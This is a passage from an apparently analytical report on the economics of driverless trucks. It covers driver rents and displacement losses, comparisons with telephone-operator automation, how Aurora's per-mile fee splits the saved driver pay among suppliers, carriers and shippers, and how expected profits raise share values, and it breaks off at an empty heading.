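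They also check whether people moved out of jobs that few workers quit. Low quit rates suggest high rents, because people seldom leave a job that pays them more than they need to stay. Hardship pay doesn't give them the same reason to stay, since it only offsets something unpleasant. Their estimates across all measures range from 19% to 44.5%, with a central figure of 35%. Lost rents account for about a fifth of the relative wage decline in exposed groups. Automation's cost savings raised US productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60% to 90% of that gain.

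Like the earlier comparisons, these estimates leave out the automation of driving. Whether the argument fits trucking depends on the kind of carrier. Truckload carriers pay modestly and lose drivers at a very high rate, so by the quit-rate test their jobs carry little rent. Less-than-truckload carriers keep their drivers, and in Viscelli's figures their terminal-to-terminal drivers earned 48% more than dry-van truckload drivers. The terminal-to-terminal drivers also know when they will be home, so hardship cannot explain the difference. Some of it arises because better carriers can choose safer and more experienced drivers, but much of the rest is probably rent. The same would apply to any private fleet with high pay, regular routes and low turnover.

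Drivers at truckload carriers could earn some rent despite high turnover. A driver who moves from one carrier to another shows that the first job was no better than others in trucking, but may still strongly prefer trucking to other work. Driverless trucks could reduce demand for long-haul drivers at every carrier, so pay across the occupation matters more than pay at any one carrier.

Drivers' larger rents give less-than-truckload carriers a stronger incentive to automate, and their fixed routes between terminals suit the technology. Yet Aurora's early customers include Werner and Hirschbach, both known mainly for truckload freight. Union contracts may slow adoption in the best-paid jobs, and truckload carriers have more long-distance work to automate.

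### Earnings after mass layoffs

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) is the best-known measurement of what people lose with a long-held job. It followed Pennsylvania workers who had been at the same firm for at least six years and left between 1980 and 1986. The study focused on firms whose workforce had shrunk by 30% or more, so that most of these departures would be layoffs. It used state records to compare the workers' quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986 with those of people who kept their jobs.

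Displaced workers who left in late 1981 earned $2,108 less in 1986 than they had averaged in 1974–79, after inflation. Over the same years, workers with stable jobs gained $3,095. The displaced workers' pay would also have grown if they had stayed, so their full loss is $5,203 a year, more than twice the drop in their own pay.

Across all the displaced workers, earnings were about 40% below their expected level in the first year and about 25% below it in the fifth. Unemployment explains at most a quarter of the total loss, and lower pay in later jobs explains the rest. In the study's combined category of transport, communications and utilities, the loss grew from 31% in the first year to 33% in the fifth. If the 294,000 exposed drivers lost 33% of their pay, the total would be about $5.9 billion a year, compared with $3.8 billion if they all moved to driving light trucks.

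Losses also depended on local conditions. Workers laid off in Pittsburgh during the slump of 1982 were losing 34% of their earnings after five years, while those laid off in Philadelphia in the much better market of 1985 were losing 19%. These estimates cover only workers with long service, about 18% of displaced workers nationally, so they fit a driver with 15 years at one carrier much better than a newcomer who would have quit within months.

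It is less clear why the losses were so large. Even people who found work in the same narrow industry lost around a fifth of their earnings, which suggests that they lost something tied to the old employer. But Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, found that employers' pay premiums explained only 17% of the losses among Washington State workers who lost jobs in the Great Recession. That leaves a large role for other causes, such as the loss of a good match between a worker and a particular job.

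A truck driver's skills transfer easily between carriers, so an ordinary layoff should cost a driver less than it cost a Pennsylvania steelworker. But a driver laid off because of automation may find that other carriers are replacing drivers too.

### When the occupation changes or shrinks

Two studies suggest that losing an occupation is worse than losing an employer. The economist Sarah Bana found that people displaced from shrinking occupations find it considerably harder to get similar pay than people displaced from shrinking industries. Unlike an accountant who leaves a shrinking industry, a long-haul driver cannot do the same job in another industry if trucks there also drive themselves.

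Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. According to a summary of the same title, they measured this change by how much job advertisements in each occupation added computer and software requirements between 2007 and 2017. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paid occupations where they could still use their old ones. Drivers face a somewhat different problem, because the long-haul job itself would disappear on the automated routes and a software course would not get it back, but they too could end up in lower-paid work.

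Gradual decline in an occupation seems to do workers far less damage than a mass layoff. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed Swedish workers from the mid-1980s to 2013. It used US careers guides to identify occupations in which employment later fell by at least 25%, then compared Swedes who had started in them with similar people in other occupations. Those in declining occupations lost 2% to 5% of their total earnings over the period. The lowest-paid third in each of these occupations lost 8% to 11%.

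Employers can often shrink an occupation by hiring fewer people and letting others retire, and this need not make the local economy collapse. Sweden also spends heavily on helping people find work and retrain, which may have kept losses down, though Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, where their estimates are less precise. Their average loss includes many people who never lost a job, so it understates the losses of those who did.

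The Swedish experience is therefore a good guide to the slow and medium paths in Taylor and Waschik's model of driverless trucking, where carriers avoid layoffs. On the fast path, laid-off drivers would be more like the Pennsylvania workers.

### Telephone operators

The automation of telephone switching is a closer technological match to driverless trucks. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced local operators with mechanical switches in over half of the US network, one city at a time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, linked women's census records ten years apart to see what happened to the operators. They compared operators in cities that had switched with operators in cities that had not yet done so, and with similar women in other jobs.

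Many telephone operators would have left the job within ten years anyway. In cities that kept manual exchanges, operators were about 25 percentage points more likely than similar women to be operators a decade later. Mechanical switching reduced this gap by 8.7 points, or about a third, and by 13.9 points for operators aged 26 and over. Some operators, especially older ones, left paid work, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Of 78 displaced operators in a government survey, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries, often at lower wages.

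Younger women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. If trucking follows the same pattern, people now at school will find other careers with little trouble, and current truckers will bear most of the losses.

Most telephone operators, however, were young, and many women at that time left paid work as they got older. Long-haul drivers tend to be much older, so the older operators are probably the better comparison. But carriers will probably take years to replace their trucks, whereas an exchange could replace its operators almost overnight.

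### The lifetime cost for one driver

Consider a driver aged 45 who earns $61,540, loses the job, spends six months out of work and then earns $48,780 until retiring at 65. To express the loss as a single sum, economists discount future income, because a dollar in 20 years is worth less than a dollar today. With a yearly gap G, a discount rate r and n years, the present value of the gap is

PV = G × (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r

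With G at $12,760, r at 4% after inflation and n at 20, the formula gives a loss of about $173,000. The six months out of work add $24,000, which is half a year at the next-best pay, because the formula already counts the gap between that and trucking pay for those months. The total is about $198,000, or 3.2 years of trucking pay. This estimate ignores benefits, taxes and unemployment insurance.

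Using the same discount rate, Jacobson and colleagues estimated a similar multiple: workers lost an average of about $80,000 in 1987 dollars up to retirement, or 3.3 years of their earlier pay. The agreement is partly chance, because these workers were younger and lost a larger share of their earnings, and the total included losses from before they left their firms.

| Change to the example | Present value of the loss |
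|---|---|
| None | $198,000 |
| Discount rate of 7% | $160,000 |
| Gap closes steadily over ten years | $85,000 |
| Next job pays only 5% less | $71,000 |
| Next job pays 33% less, as in Pennsylvania's transport group | $295,000 |
| Driver is 60, with five years left to work | $81,000 |
| Driver is 60 and never works again | $274,000 |
| Driver values being home at $8,000 a year | $89,000 |

A driver's estimated loss depends more on the next job than on the discount rate. A driver who finds local work in a heavy truck at nearly the same pay loses about a third as much as one who moves to a delivery van. Newcomers who would have left trucking within a year lose very little in any case, so multiplying $198,000 by the number of jobs that disappear would overstate the total loss.

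The driver also loses wealth in a broad sense, because their future earnings are now worth $198,000 less. For many people, future earnings are worth more than their house and savings.

### Drivers who keep their jobs

Displaced drivers will look for other driving jobs, and the extra applicants will hold down pay for people who already have those jobs. If all 294,000 exposed jobs disappeared, almost 1.8 million employed heavy-truck drivers would remain, earning about $106 billion a year. If competition lowered their pay by 2% (an invented figure), they would lose $2.1 billion a year, more than half of what the displaced drivers lose by moving to light trucks. Employers such as concrete makers and waste firms would be the first to gain from the lower pay, even if they never bought a driverless truck.

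Automation can also weaken drivers' bargaining power before it replaces anyone. A driver might accept $52,000 a year to stay, while the carrier would pay up to $80,000 to keep them. If they settle halfway, the driver earns $66,000. If a driverless truck then becomes available that would do the same work for the equivalent of $64,000, the carrier will pay the driver no more than that, and the halfway point falls to $58,000. The driver loses $8,000 a year, all of which initially goes to the carrier.

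Lower pay can in turn protect jobs. Displaced workers add to the supply of labour, so wages fall and firms save less by automating further. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes this feedback but argues that it is too weak to stop firms from automating more than would be good for the economy as a whole. In trucking it could be quite strong at first. In the comparison of costs per mile, a carrier saves 22 cents by replacing a driver who costs $1.03, so cutting the driver's cost by about 21% would remove the saving. Light-truck pay is also about 21% below heavy-truck pay, so many drivers might accept a large pay cut to keep their jobs, and job counts would then show no loss.

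Evidence from other industries suggests that workers who keep their jobs also lose income. In Pennsylvania, people who kept their jobs at shrinking firms lost about a fifth as much as those who left. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and found that exposure to labour-saving technology lowers workers' earnings. Owner-operators could also lose money on their trucks. If driverless trucks push freight rates down, an ordinary truck earns less and its resale value falls, but the owner still owes the same amount on the loan.

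### Competition from robotaxis

Ride-hail drivers in several US cities already compete with driverless vehicles, and the evidence on their pay is mixed. The Rideshare Guy, a newsletter for drivers, reported that hourly pay fell by 3.8% to 6.9% over a year in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix, but rose by 1.0% in markets without robotaxis. Some experienced drivers in Austin said their earnings had fallen by 30% to 40%.

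Gridwise, which supplied those pay figures, has since published more encouraging ones. Its *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* (2026) compares the second quarter of 2024 with the same quarter of 2026. San Francisco drivers earned 16% more in the later quarter. The median price of a ride stayed at $16.95, but the platform's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. The platforms' percentage fee fell by 17.6% across five cities with robotaxis but rose by 6.9% nationwide.

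One possible explanation is that robotaxis compete with Uber and Lyft as well as with their drivers, and the platforms gave up some of their own income to keep drivers working. In that case, competition from robotaxis would have moved money from capital to labour, at least for a while. But Gridwise warns that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets. Quarterly earnings also depend on how many hours people drive, so a 16% rise does not contradict the earlier fall in hourly pay.

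Truck drivers are unlikely to have the same protection. San Francisco's platforms kept 19% of the fare in 2024, so they could cut their fee. The carrier in Aurora's example has almost nothing to give up, because it keeps only about 3% of its revenue when it uses a human driver.

Robotaxis have also generally been no cheaper than human drivers. Waymo's rides in San Francisco cost about 12.7% more than Uber's and 27.3% more than Lyft's, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, down from a premium of 30% to 40% in mid-2025. Tesla's small service was much cheaper, but its cars took far longer to arrive. Some passengers may pay extra for a car without a driver, but shippers have no such reason to pay more for a driverless truck. Once these trucks are common, they will probably put more pressure on drivers' pay than robotaxis have so far.

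### Could some drivers be better off?

Long-haul driving is dangerous, lonely and bad for family life, and many people who try it quit within months. One argument is therefore that automation removes a job few people want, and that drivers who move to local work may gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept part of this argument. In their model, replacing a worker whose high pay only compensates for danger or discomfort is efficient, because automation removes a real hardship.

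Yearly pay can also make long-haul work look better than it is. A long-haul driver who earns $61,540 working 60 hours a week for 50 weeks makes $20.51 an hour. A light-truck driver who earns $48,780 working 45 hours a week, also for 50 weeks, makes $21.68 an hour. These hours are assumptions, and some local jobs have very long hours too, but a driver who moves from the first job to the second can lose a fifth of their income without any fall in hourly pay.

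Most long-haul drivers who would prefer a local job at lower pay could already have taken one. Short-haul trucking has many vacancies every year, so those who stay on the road for decades presumably prefer the long-haul job, or at least need the money. Some may stay because they owe money on a truck or because the good local jobs are full. A layoff would get them home, but they would still have the debt or the same lack of good local jobs.

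Being laid off from a dangerous job does not necessarily make someone healthier. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) linked Pennsylvania men's earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s with national death records up to 2006, and found that displaced workers can have higher death rates. For a truck driver, the lower risk of a fatal crash would offset some of that harm, but it is unclear how much.

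## Who captures the saved driver pay

A carrier that replaces a driver saves about $1.03 per mile in driver pay, based on ATRI's average. Most of that money goes first to the company that supplies the driving system. The truck maker may also charge more for a truck that can run with no one on board. The carrier keeps the rest unless its customers, the shippers, negotiate lower rates. The shippers may then charge consumers less.

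### One mile of driver pay

Aurora plans to charge at least 85 cents a mile for its driving system. At 85 cents, the carrier saves 18 cents a mile. If the system costs an assumed 50 cents a mile to run, the supplier earns 35 cents above its running costs, so the two divide 53 cents of the saved driver pay. The other 50 cents covers the cost of running the system in place of a driver.

Much of that 50 cents still goes to workers, including remote assistants, roadside technicians and the engineers who keep the software and maps up to date. Another part pays for equipment. According to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026), Goldman Sachs puts the computers, sensors and software at $125,000 to $150,000 per truck, on top of about $200,000 for the truck itself. Over a million miles, this added equipment costs about 14 cents a mile. Goldman expects its price to fall to $35,000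 to $40,000 by 2035, or about 4 cents a mile.

| Where the $1.03 goes | Cents per mile | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance, one specialist per ten trucks | 10 | Wages |
| On-site support, one $1,000 call-out every 20,000 miles | 5 | Wages |
| Sensors and computers | 14 | Equipment |
| Software upkeep, maps, computing and insurance | 21 | Engineers' wages, purchases from other firms |
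| Supplier's margin | 35 | Research, overheads, profit |
| Carrier's saving | 18 | Profit or lower freight rates |

If engineers receive 12 of the 21 cents in the fourth row, the supplier's running costs include about 27 cents of wages, roughly a quarter of what the driver cost. Spending on equipment also goes to factory workers and to the owners of the firms that make chips and sensors. So some of the drivers' lost pay remains labour income, but it goes to other workers.

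The supplier also has to pay for research out of its 35 cents a mile. Transport Topics reported that Aurora spent $211 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million overall. At that pace, research costs about $844 million a year. A margin of 35 cents a mile would cover that only if Aurora's system drove 2.4 billion miles a year, which would take nearly 11,000 trucks at 225,000 miles each.

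By March 2026 Aurora had also accumulated losses of $5.4 billion, which would take another 15 billion miles to recover. Most of its investors' money has so far gone to paying engineers. If the investors recover that money and earn an ordinary return on it, that return will be capital income but hardly a windfall.

### Pricing against the driver's wage

A supplier with no rivals has little reason to base its fee on its own costs. It can charge almost as much as a human driver costs, because a driver is the carrier's alternative. Aurora presents its price this way in its *2Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and Trucking Dive (2026) reported that chief financial officer David Maday did the same in remarks to investors in March 2026. The carrier saves the difference between the fee and the driver's cost, which gives it a reason to go to the trouble of switching.

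Might a monopolist cut its fee anyway, to attract more freight? Let P be the freight rate per mile, C the full cost of running a driverless truck, and e the percentage by which freight grows when rates fall by 1%. If the whole fee cut reaches shippers, a lower fee raises the supplier's profit only when

e > P/(P − C)

ATRI's average cost of a human-driven mile, $2.34, can serve as the freight rate. Everything except the driver costs about $1.31, so with a 50-cent driving system C is $1.81 and the threshold is 4.4. With a response that strong, cutting rates to $1.81 would roughly triple the freight moved by truck, which is hard to believe when trucks already carry most freight. A monopolist would therefore keep its fee just below the cost of a driver. On long routes where a driver costs only 77 cents a mile, the monopolist would have to charge less than 85 cents or convince carriers that faster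 delivery is worth the difference.

This also means that drivers who accept lower pay limit what the supplier can charge, and so help shippers at their own expense.

Aurora's announced prices fit this account. Its indicative fee rose between 2025 and 2026, while it was preparing much cheaper hardware. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, told analysts in July 2026 that further cuts in hardware costs would bring the company to the margins it ultimately expects, which means Aurora plans to keep those savings. But no carrier is running trucks under the planned fee yet, and large customers may negotiate a lower one.

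One driverless load also has a published price. In spring 2026 Bot Auto, a Texas developer, hauled freight 230 miles between Houston and Dallas for Ryan Transportation, a freight broker. Axios reported that the trip cost Bot Auto $1.89 a mile, compared with $2.26 for an ordinary truck, and earned $2.70. At that price, an ordinary truck would have made a profit of 44 cents a mile, while the driverless one made 81 cents. There is no evidence in these figures that the customer received a discount.

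That is weak evidence because it covers one trip, Bot Auto calculated the cost itself, and the $2.26 is a national average. Goldman's estimate for driverless trucks in general was $8.60 a mile, so Goldman and Bot Auto are probably counting different costs. Goldman thinks its figure could fall to $2 by 2035. If it did and nothing else changed, the total saving to divide would be 26 cents a mile, about half the 53 cents in the example.

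A supplier could keep the carrier's 18 cents as well by hauling the freight itself, as Aurora does now. Yet Trucking Dive reports that analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, consider the per-mile fee more lucrative for Aurora. They are probably comparing percentage margins. In the worked example, hauling the freight earns 53 cents on revenue of $2.34, a margin of 23%, while the fee model earns 35 cents on a fee of 85 cents, a margin of 41%. Under the fee model, carriers also put up the $200,000 for each truck, so Aurora gives up part of the saving on every mile in order to grow with their money.

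### Why the first trucks keep the saving

If a route has 1,000 loads a week and enough driverless trucks to haul 100, the other 900 still need human drivers. Carriers will not keep hauling those loads for long unless the rate covers the drivers' cost, so shippers pay about $2.34 a mile. A carrier with a driverless truck can charge the same rate, and the saving stays with that carrier and its supplier.

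Now suppose driverless trucks can haul all 1,000 loads. A carrier with an idle driverless truck can win work by charging a little less than $2.34, and its rivals have to match that price. Human-driven trucks leave the route, and the rate falls towards the cost of a driverless mile. That cost includes the supplier's fee, so how much shippers gain also depends on competition between suppliers.

| Suppliers and fee | Driverless trucks on the route | Supplier gains | Carrier gains | Shipper gains |
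|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, $0.85 | Few | $0.35 | $0.18 | $0 |
| One, $0.85 | Enough for all freight | $0.35 | $0 | $0.18 |
| One, just under $1.03 | Enough for all freight | $0.53 | $0 | $0 |
| Several, $0.50 | Few | $0 | $0.53 | $0 |
| Several, $0.50 | Enough for all freight | $0 | $0 | $0.53 |

Shippers do worst in the third row, where carriers compete as hard as they can but a single supplier raises its fee and takes all the saved driver pay. The fourth row is unlikely to last, because suppliers who can sell every system they build have no reason to cut the price. Aurora said in July 2026 that customers had already reserved all 200 trucks it planned to have running by the end of the year.

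Human-driven trucks will set most freight rates for years. Hirschbach's 500 Aurora trucks are due over 2027 and 2028, if the two companies complete the deal. Kodiak has an agreement with the carrier DTL Transport for 75 trucks on similar driver-as-a-service terms (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*). At 225,000 miles each, these 575 trucks would cover about 129 million miles a year. That is 0.3% of the miles covered by the 425,000 long-haul drivers, if those drivers average 100,000 miles each.

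Rates on a single busy route could change much sooner. The same 575 trucks could make about 10,000 one-way trips a week on a 240-mile route such as Dallas–Houston, and might well affect rates there without noticeably changing them in the rest of the country.

The change may also be more gradual than the example suggests. Rates respond to the number of trucks available. ATRI found that they rose in early 2026 mostly because the industry had lost capacity, not because there was more freight. Adding driverless trucks should push rates down, even before those trucks can serve a whole route. A carrier that already owns an ordinary truck may also keep running it at a loss for a while, as long as the rate covers fuel and wages, so shippers could see lower rates before human-driven trucks disappear.

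### How many suppliers will there be?

In August 2026, Aurora had a lead in driverless heavy trucks, which is much easier to lose than a monopoly. Thoelcke (2026), in *5 Strategic Buyers That Could Transform Aurora Innovation Into an Industry Powerhouse*, called it "a monopoly position" because only Aurora's trucks ran at scale on public roads. But that scale was about 25 trucks, and Bot Auto had already completed its trip on the same stretch of Texas highway.

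No federal agency approves driving systems for trucks before they go on the road. Axios notes that no special rules apply to them and that operators certify their own safety. A newcomer therefore needs to convince truck makers, insurers and carriers, and a long record of safe driving is the best way to do that.

Such records take time to build. If a system drives n miles without a crash, and crashes happen independently, a standard rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true crash rate is below 3/n per mile. Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles without a collision attributed to its system would put the rate of such collisions below one per 147,000 miles. Showing that a system causes fewer than one serious crash per million miles would take 3 million miles without one, or a year's driving by 13 busy trucks. Fatal crashes are far rarer, and showing a rate below one per 100 million miles would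 take 300 million miles without one, or a year's driving by more than 1,300 busy trucks. Developers supplement road miles with simulation, but a cautious carrier may still prefer the supplier with the most real miles.

Maps look like a weaker barrier. Aurora validated its driverless service between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of starting supervised runs there, and Maday said that adding Oklahoma City also took weeks. A supplier with a good system can apparently enter a rival's route quickly, so a local monopoly should not last long once two or three suppliers have good systems.

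Research costs are a bigger obstacle while the market is small. Aurora's current research spending comes to about $7.50 a mile when spread over the 112 million miles a year that Hirschbach's 500 trucks might cover. But Yahoo Finance's *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings* describes an accelerated scenario, produced for Aurora by the consultancy Steer Group, in which 170,000 driverless trucks cover 33 billion miles a year by 2035. If five suppliers shared that market equally and each spent as much on research as Aurora does now, they could recover the money with 13 cents a mile.

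Competition could then bring the fee down to about 63 cents, assuming the 50 cents already includes an ordinary return on equipment. Shippers would gain 40 cents a mile instead of 53. A 50-cent fee could last only if it also covered research.

Two suppliers may not be enough to push fees down. Aurora tells investors roughly what it intends to charge, so a rival can set its fee at 84 cents without starting a price war. Carriers will also likely find it hard to switch suppliers once they have bought trucks with one company's sensors and computers built in. Suppliers would compete for a carrier's next order, but the carrier would keep paying the old fee on the trucks it already had unless its contract protected it.

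### Truck makers

A driving system needs a truck with backup steering and brakes, and few companies make heavy trucks. Aurora's partners Paccar and Volvo account for about half the market, according to the financial news site MarketBeat. This gives Paccar power over Aurora. When Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, the carriers lost their wage saving. Aurora restored driverless service by buying trucks from International and having Roush fit them with the equipment, but this took more than a year.

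A truck maker could charge more for a suitable truck. An extra $50,000, spread over 600,000 miles, is about eight cents a mile, or nearly half of the carrier's 18 cents.

Volvo has gone further by setting up its own freight business, Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which buys Aurora's driving system and sells driverless haulage to shippers. Urmson told analysts that Volvo projects $3 billion in autonomous revenue within five years and that the two companies have agreed how to divide the proceeds, but Aurora hasn't published the terms. Aurora can put its system in several makes of truck, and Volvo also works with Waabi. If either company had no alternative partner, the other could demand much more of the 53 cents.

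### Carriers, private fleets and large shippers

Carriers have a great deal to gain at first. In Aurora's Fort Worth–Phoenix example, a carrier with a human driver makes six cents a mile, so another 18 cents would quadruple its profit. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) promised its customers the potential for "several-fold higher profit per truck". But Urmson also said in July 2026 that carriers not using the technology within five years won't be competitive in long-haul freight. If he is right, every surviving carrier will have it and none will have a cost advantage over the others, so only early buyers would earn the extra profit, and only temporarily.

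Thin margins suggest that carriers struggle to hold on to savings. Urmson told an analyst that customers were signing up less to cut driver costs than to add capacity, win business and use their equipment better. To win business from rivals, a carrier usually has to offer shippers a lower price or better service.

Large shippers may not have to wait for that. They already make carriers bid against each other, and they can read about Aurora's fee. A shipper with 50 steady loads a week on one route can offer a driverless truck the constant work it needs, and might demand half of the carrier's 18 cents in return. A small shipper that books through a broker has less to bargain with, and the broker may keep any discount the carrier gives.

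Private fleets avoid this bargaining because the shipper and the carrier are the same company. In 2016 businesses produced $313 billion of trucking for themselves, slightly more than the $307 billion produced by for-hire carriers, according to *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a presentation of the Department of Transportation's modelling. But most private trucks stay local. The same presentation counts about 75,000 long-haul drivers in private fleets and 454,000 at for-hire carriers, so only about one in seven long-haul drivers works for the company that owns the freight.

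McLane, a food distributor, is testing this arrangement. Aurora's system hauls its loads between Dallas and Houston while McLane's own drivers handle local deliveries. At a fee of 85 cents, a company in McLane's position would immediately keep 18 cents a mile, whatever happened to freight rates. Its customers would benefit only if rival distributors forced it to lower its prices.

### What fuel costs reveal about pass-through

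Pass-through is the part of a cost change that reaches the buyer as a change in price. In a competitive market, it depends on how easily carriers can add trucks and how strongly shippers respond to price. Suppose every carrier's cost falls by c a mile and the freight rate falls by p. Carriers are better off by c − p, so they offer more haulage, while shippers want more because it costs them less. Supply and demand stay in balance if

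s × (c − p) = d × p

where s and d are the elasticities of supply and demand. Rearranging gives

pass-through = p/c = s/(s + d)

If the price elasticity of freight demand (d) is 0.5, shippers receive half the saving when trucks are scarce and the elasticity of supply (s) is also 0.5. They receive 91% when carriers can expand easily and s is 5. These elasticities are illustrative, but s is almost certainly larger over several years than over several weeks, since carriers need time to buy trucks. Carriers keep more of the saving when freight demand responds more to price, because the added demand limits the fall in freight rates.

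Fuel offers a practical comparison because many freight contracts include a surcharge that follows the price of diesel:

surcharge per mile = (current diesel price − base price) ÷ miles per gallon

If a contract's fuel surcharge assumes 6.5 miles per gallon, the shipper pays 15.4 cents less per mile when diesel falls by a dollar a gallon. A truck with that fuel economy saves the same amount, so the pass-through is 100% on the miles the surcharge covers. But carriers often drive empty to the next load, and the shipper usually pays the surcharge only on loaded miles. With one empty mile for every five loaded ones, the carrier saves 18.5 cents on fuel per loaded mile, and the pass-through is 83%. When diesel becomes more expensive, the carrier has to absorb the other 17% of the increase or recover it through the base rate.

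These percentages come from the contract formula and don't measure the change in the total price, because the two sides can renegotiate the base rate. Changes in fuel costs are also easier to pass on than saved wages, because diesel prices are public and change for all carriers at once. Saved wages go only to the carriers that have driverless trucks, and nothing in an ordinary contract passes them on automatically. The surcharge is therefore a better guide to a market in which every carrier has driverless trucks than to the next few years.

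Freight rates can also rise sharply while pay in the industry barely moves, as happened in the third quarter of 2026. A carrier that bought driverless trucks just before such a rise would keep its whole saving and earn the higher rate. In a slump, it might have to pass most of the saving on to customers through lower rates to keep its trucks busy.

### From freight rates to household budgets

Households rarely pay long-haul carriers directly, so they gain when manufacturers and retailers pay less for freight and then lower their prices. On a 1,000-mile trip, a saving of 53 cents a mile comes to $530. If the trailer holds 20,000 items, that is less than three cents an item. Retailers may well leave their prices unchanged for a while, in which case their owners keep the money. Competition should eventually make retailers pass most of it on to customers, though probably more slowly in places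 with only one large store.

The total saving is still worth having. If long-haul drivers cover 42.5 billion miles a year and shippers save 53 cents a mile, the saving is $22.5 billion, or about $170 for each of roughly 130 million households. At 18 cents a mile, it is about $60 per household. Both estimates assume that shippers pass the full saving on to US households, although some of the freight is exports or goods that governments buy.

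Steer's scenario gives a similar result. It forecasts that consumers will save $9 billion a year, which is about $70 per household or 27 cents per driverless mile, and part of that presumably comes from cheaper fuel. But driverless trucks have only about 15% of the trucking market in 2035 in this scenario. If they were spread evenly over the country's routes, rates would still depend on the cost of human-driven trucks, and consumers would gain very little. The forecast makes sense only if driverless trucks are concentrated on long highway routes, where their 33 billion miles would account for most of the freight.

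The Department of Transportation's model estimates a welfare gain of $35 to $69 per person a year, or about $90 to $170 for a household of two and a half people. This estimate includes the value of fewer deaths and injuries. It leaves out the supplier's fee, so it is closer to the last row of the table than to a market with one dominant supplier.

Drivers share in these gains as consumers. But based on average industry pay, a driver who moves from long-haul work to a delivery van loses about $12,760 a year, and a household gain of $170 offsets little more than 1% of that loss. Poorer households tend to spend more of their income on goods, so cheaper freight probably helps them more in proportion to their income, whether or not anyone in the household ever drove a truck.

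### Does the gain go to capital or to consumers?

The argument that owners of capital will gain depends on scarcity. Few companies can supply a working system, they can build only a limited number, and the cost of human drivers still sets the freight rate. All three conditions held in 2026. Aurora based its price on the driver's wage and raised that price as its hardware became cheaper, and Bot Auto appears to have charged the ordinary market rate. While these conditions last, suppliers and the carriers that buy early will receive nearly all of any saving. For now, though, suppliers spend far more on research and operations than they earn, so their owners have a claim on future income but very little actual profit.

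The argument that consumers gain depends on new suppliers of driverless systems entering the market. Carriers already compete fiercely, new routes take only weeks to open, and a market of billions of miles could support several suppliers. If at least three or four suppliers have trucks to spare, and carriers can choose between them without replacing their fleets, the fee should fall towards the cost of the system. Most of the 53 cents would then go to shippers and, after some delay, to households.

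The argument that consumers will capture the savings is probably right about the long run if no supplier controls the truck platforms or builds a safety record that others can't match, but it describes the first several years poorly. The outcome is also likely to differ by route, with suppliers competing early on the route between Dallas and Houston and only one supplier operating on many quieter highways.

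Even full competition would not preserve labour's share of trucking income. In the worked example, direct wages for driving fall from nearly all of the $1.03 to about 27 cents, whether suppliers or shippers get the 53 cents. If suppliers keep it, profit replaces much of the lost pay. If shippers receive it, trucking income falls and goods become cheaper for everyone who buys them, including truck owners.

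## Who owns the capital, and how income becomes wealth

If suppliers of driving systems can keep part of the savings on driver pay, their shareholders may become richer years before the suppliers earn those profits. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price rises as soon as investors expect higher profits. Drivers also have a claim on future income through their wages, but they cannot sell it.

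### The value today of a future profit

Investors discount expected profit much as the earlier example discounted a driver's future pay, though at a higher rate because the profit may never come. If r is the yearly return that investors require, g is the rate at which profit grows, and profit means next year's profit, then

value = profit/(1 + r) + profit × (1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … = profit/(r − g)

The formula works only if r is larger than g. It also assumes that the profit lasts forever.

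In the earlier example, a supplier had a margin of 35 cents a mile before research and overheads. Suppose 10 cents is left after those costs and tax, and investors require a return of 10% a year and expect growth of 3%. Each mile the supplier drives next year is then worth $0.10/0.07, or $1.43, to its owners today. A supplier that expects to drive a billion miles next year is worth $1.43 billion.

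Now suppose a rival leaves the market and investors raise their profit forecast to 12 cents a mile. The company's value rises to $1.71 billion, and its existing shareholders are $286 million richer that day, although its trucks have driven no extra miles and no driver has lost a job. People who buy the shares afterwards pay a price that already reflects the higher expected profit, so they can expect only the ordinary 10% return.

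| Change to one assumption | Value today per yearly mile |
|---|---|
| None | $1.43 |
| Profit grows at 5% a year | $2.00 |
| Investors require 15% a year | $0.83 |
| Profit starts five years later | $0.89 |
| Competition ends the profit after ten years | $0.69 |
| Profit starts five years later and lasts ten years | $0.43 |

Aurora's share price shows how fast such expectations can change. The shares closed 2025 at $3.84, according to Aurora's proxy statement (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 the company sold new shares at an average of $7.50, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to regulators. The rise added about $7 billion to the value of existing shares, while Aurora's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $3 million.

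With about 2 billion shares, a price of $7.50 values Aurora at $15 billion. At the same 10% and 3%, and counting nothing else the company owns or might do, that price makes sense if Aurora earns about $1.05 billion next year. Aurora won't earn that much so soon, since Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* gives 2028 as the target for taking in more cash than it spends. If the profits start five years later, they must begin at about $1.7 billion to justify the same price. At a profit of 10 cents a mile, that would take 17 billion miles a year, or about 75,000 trucks at 225,000 miles each. Aurora had about 25 trucks in July 2026. A fleet of 75,000 would be half of the driverless market that Aurora's consultants forecast for 2035 in their accelerated scenario. At 20 cents a mile, Aurora would need half as many trucks.

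### A driver's future wages

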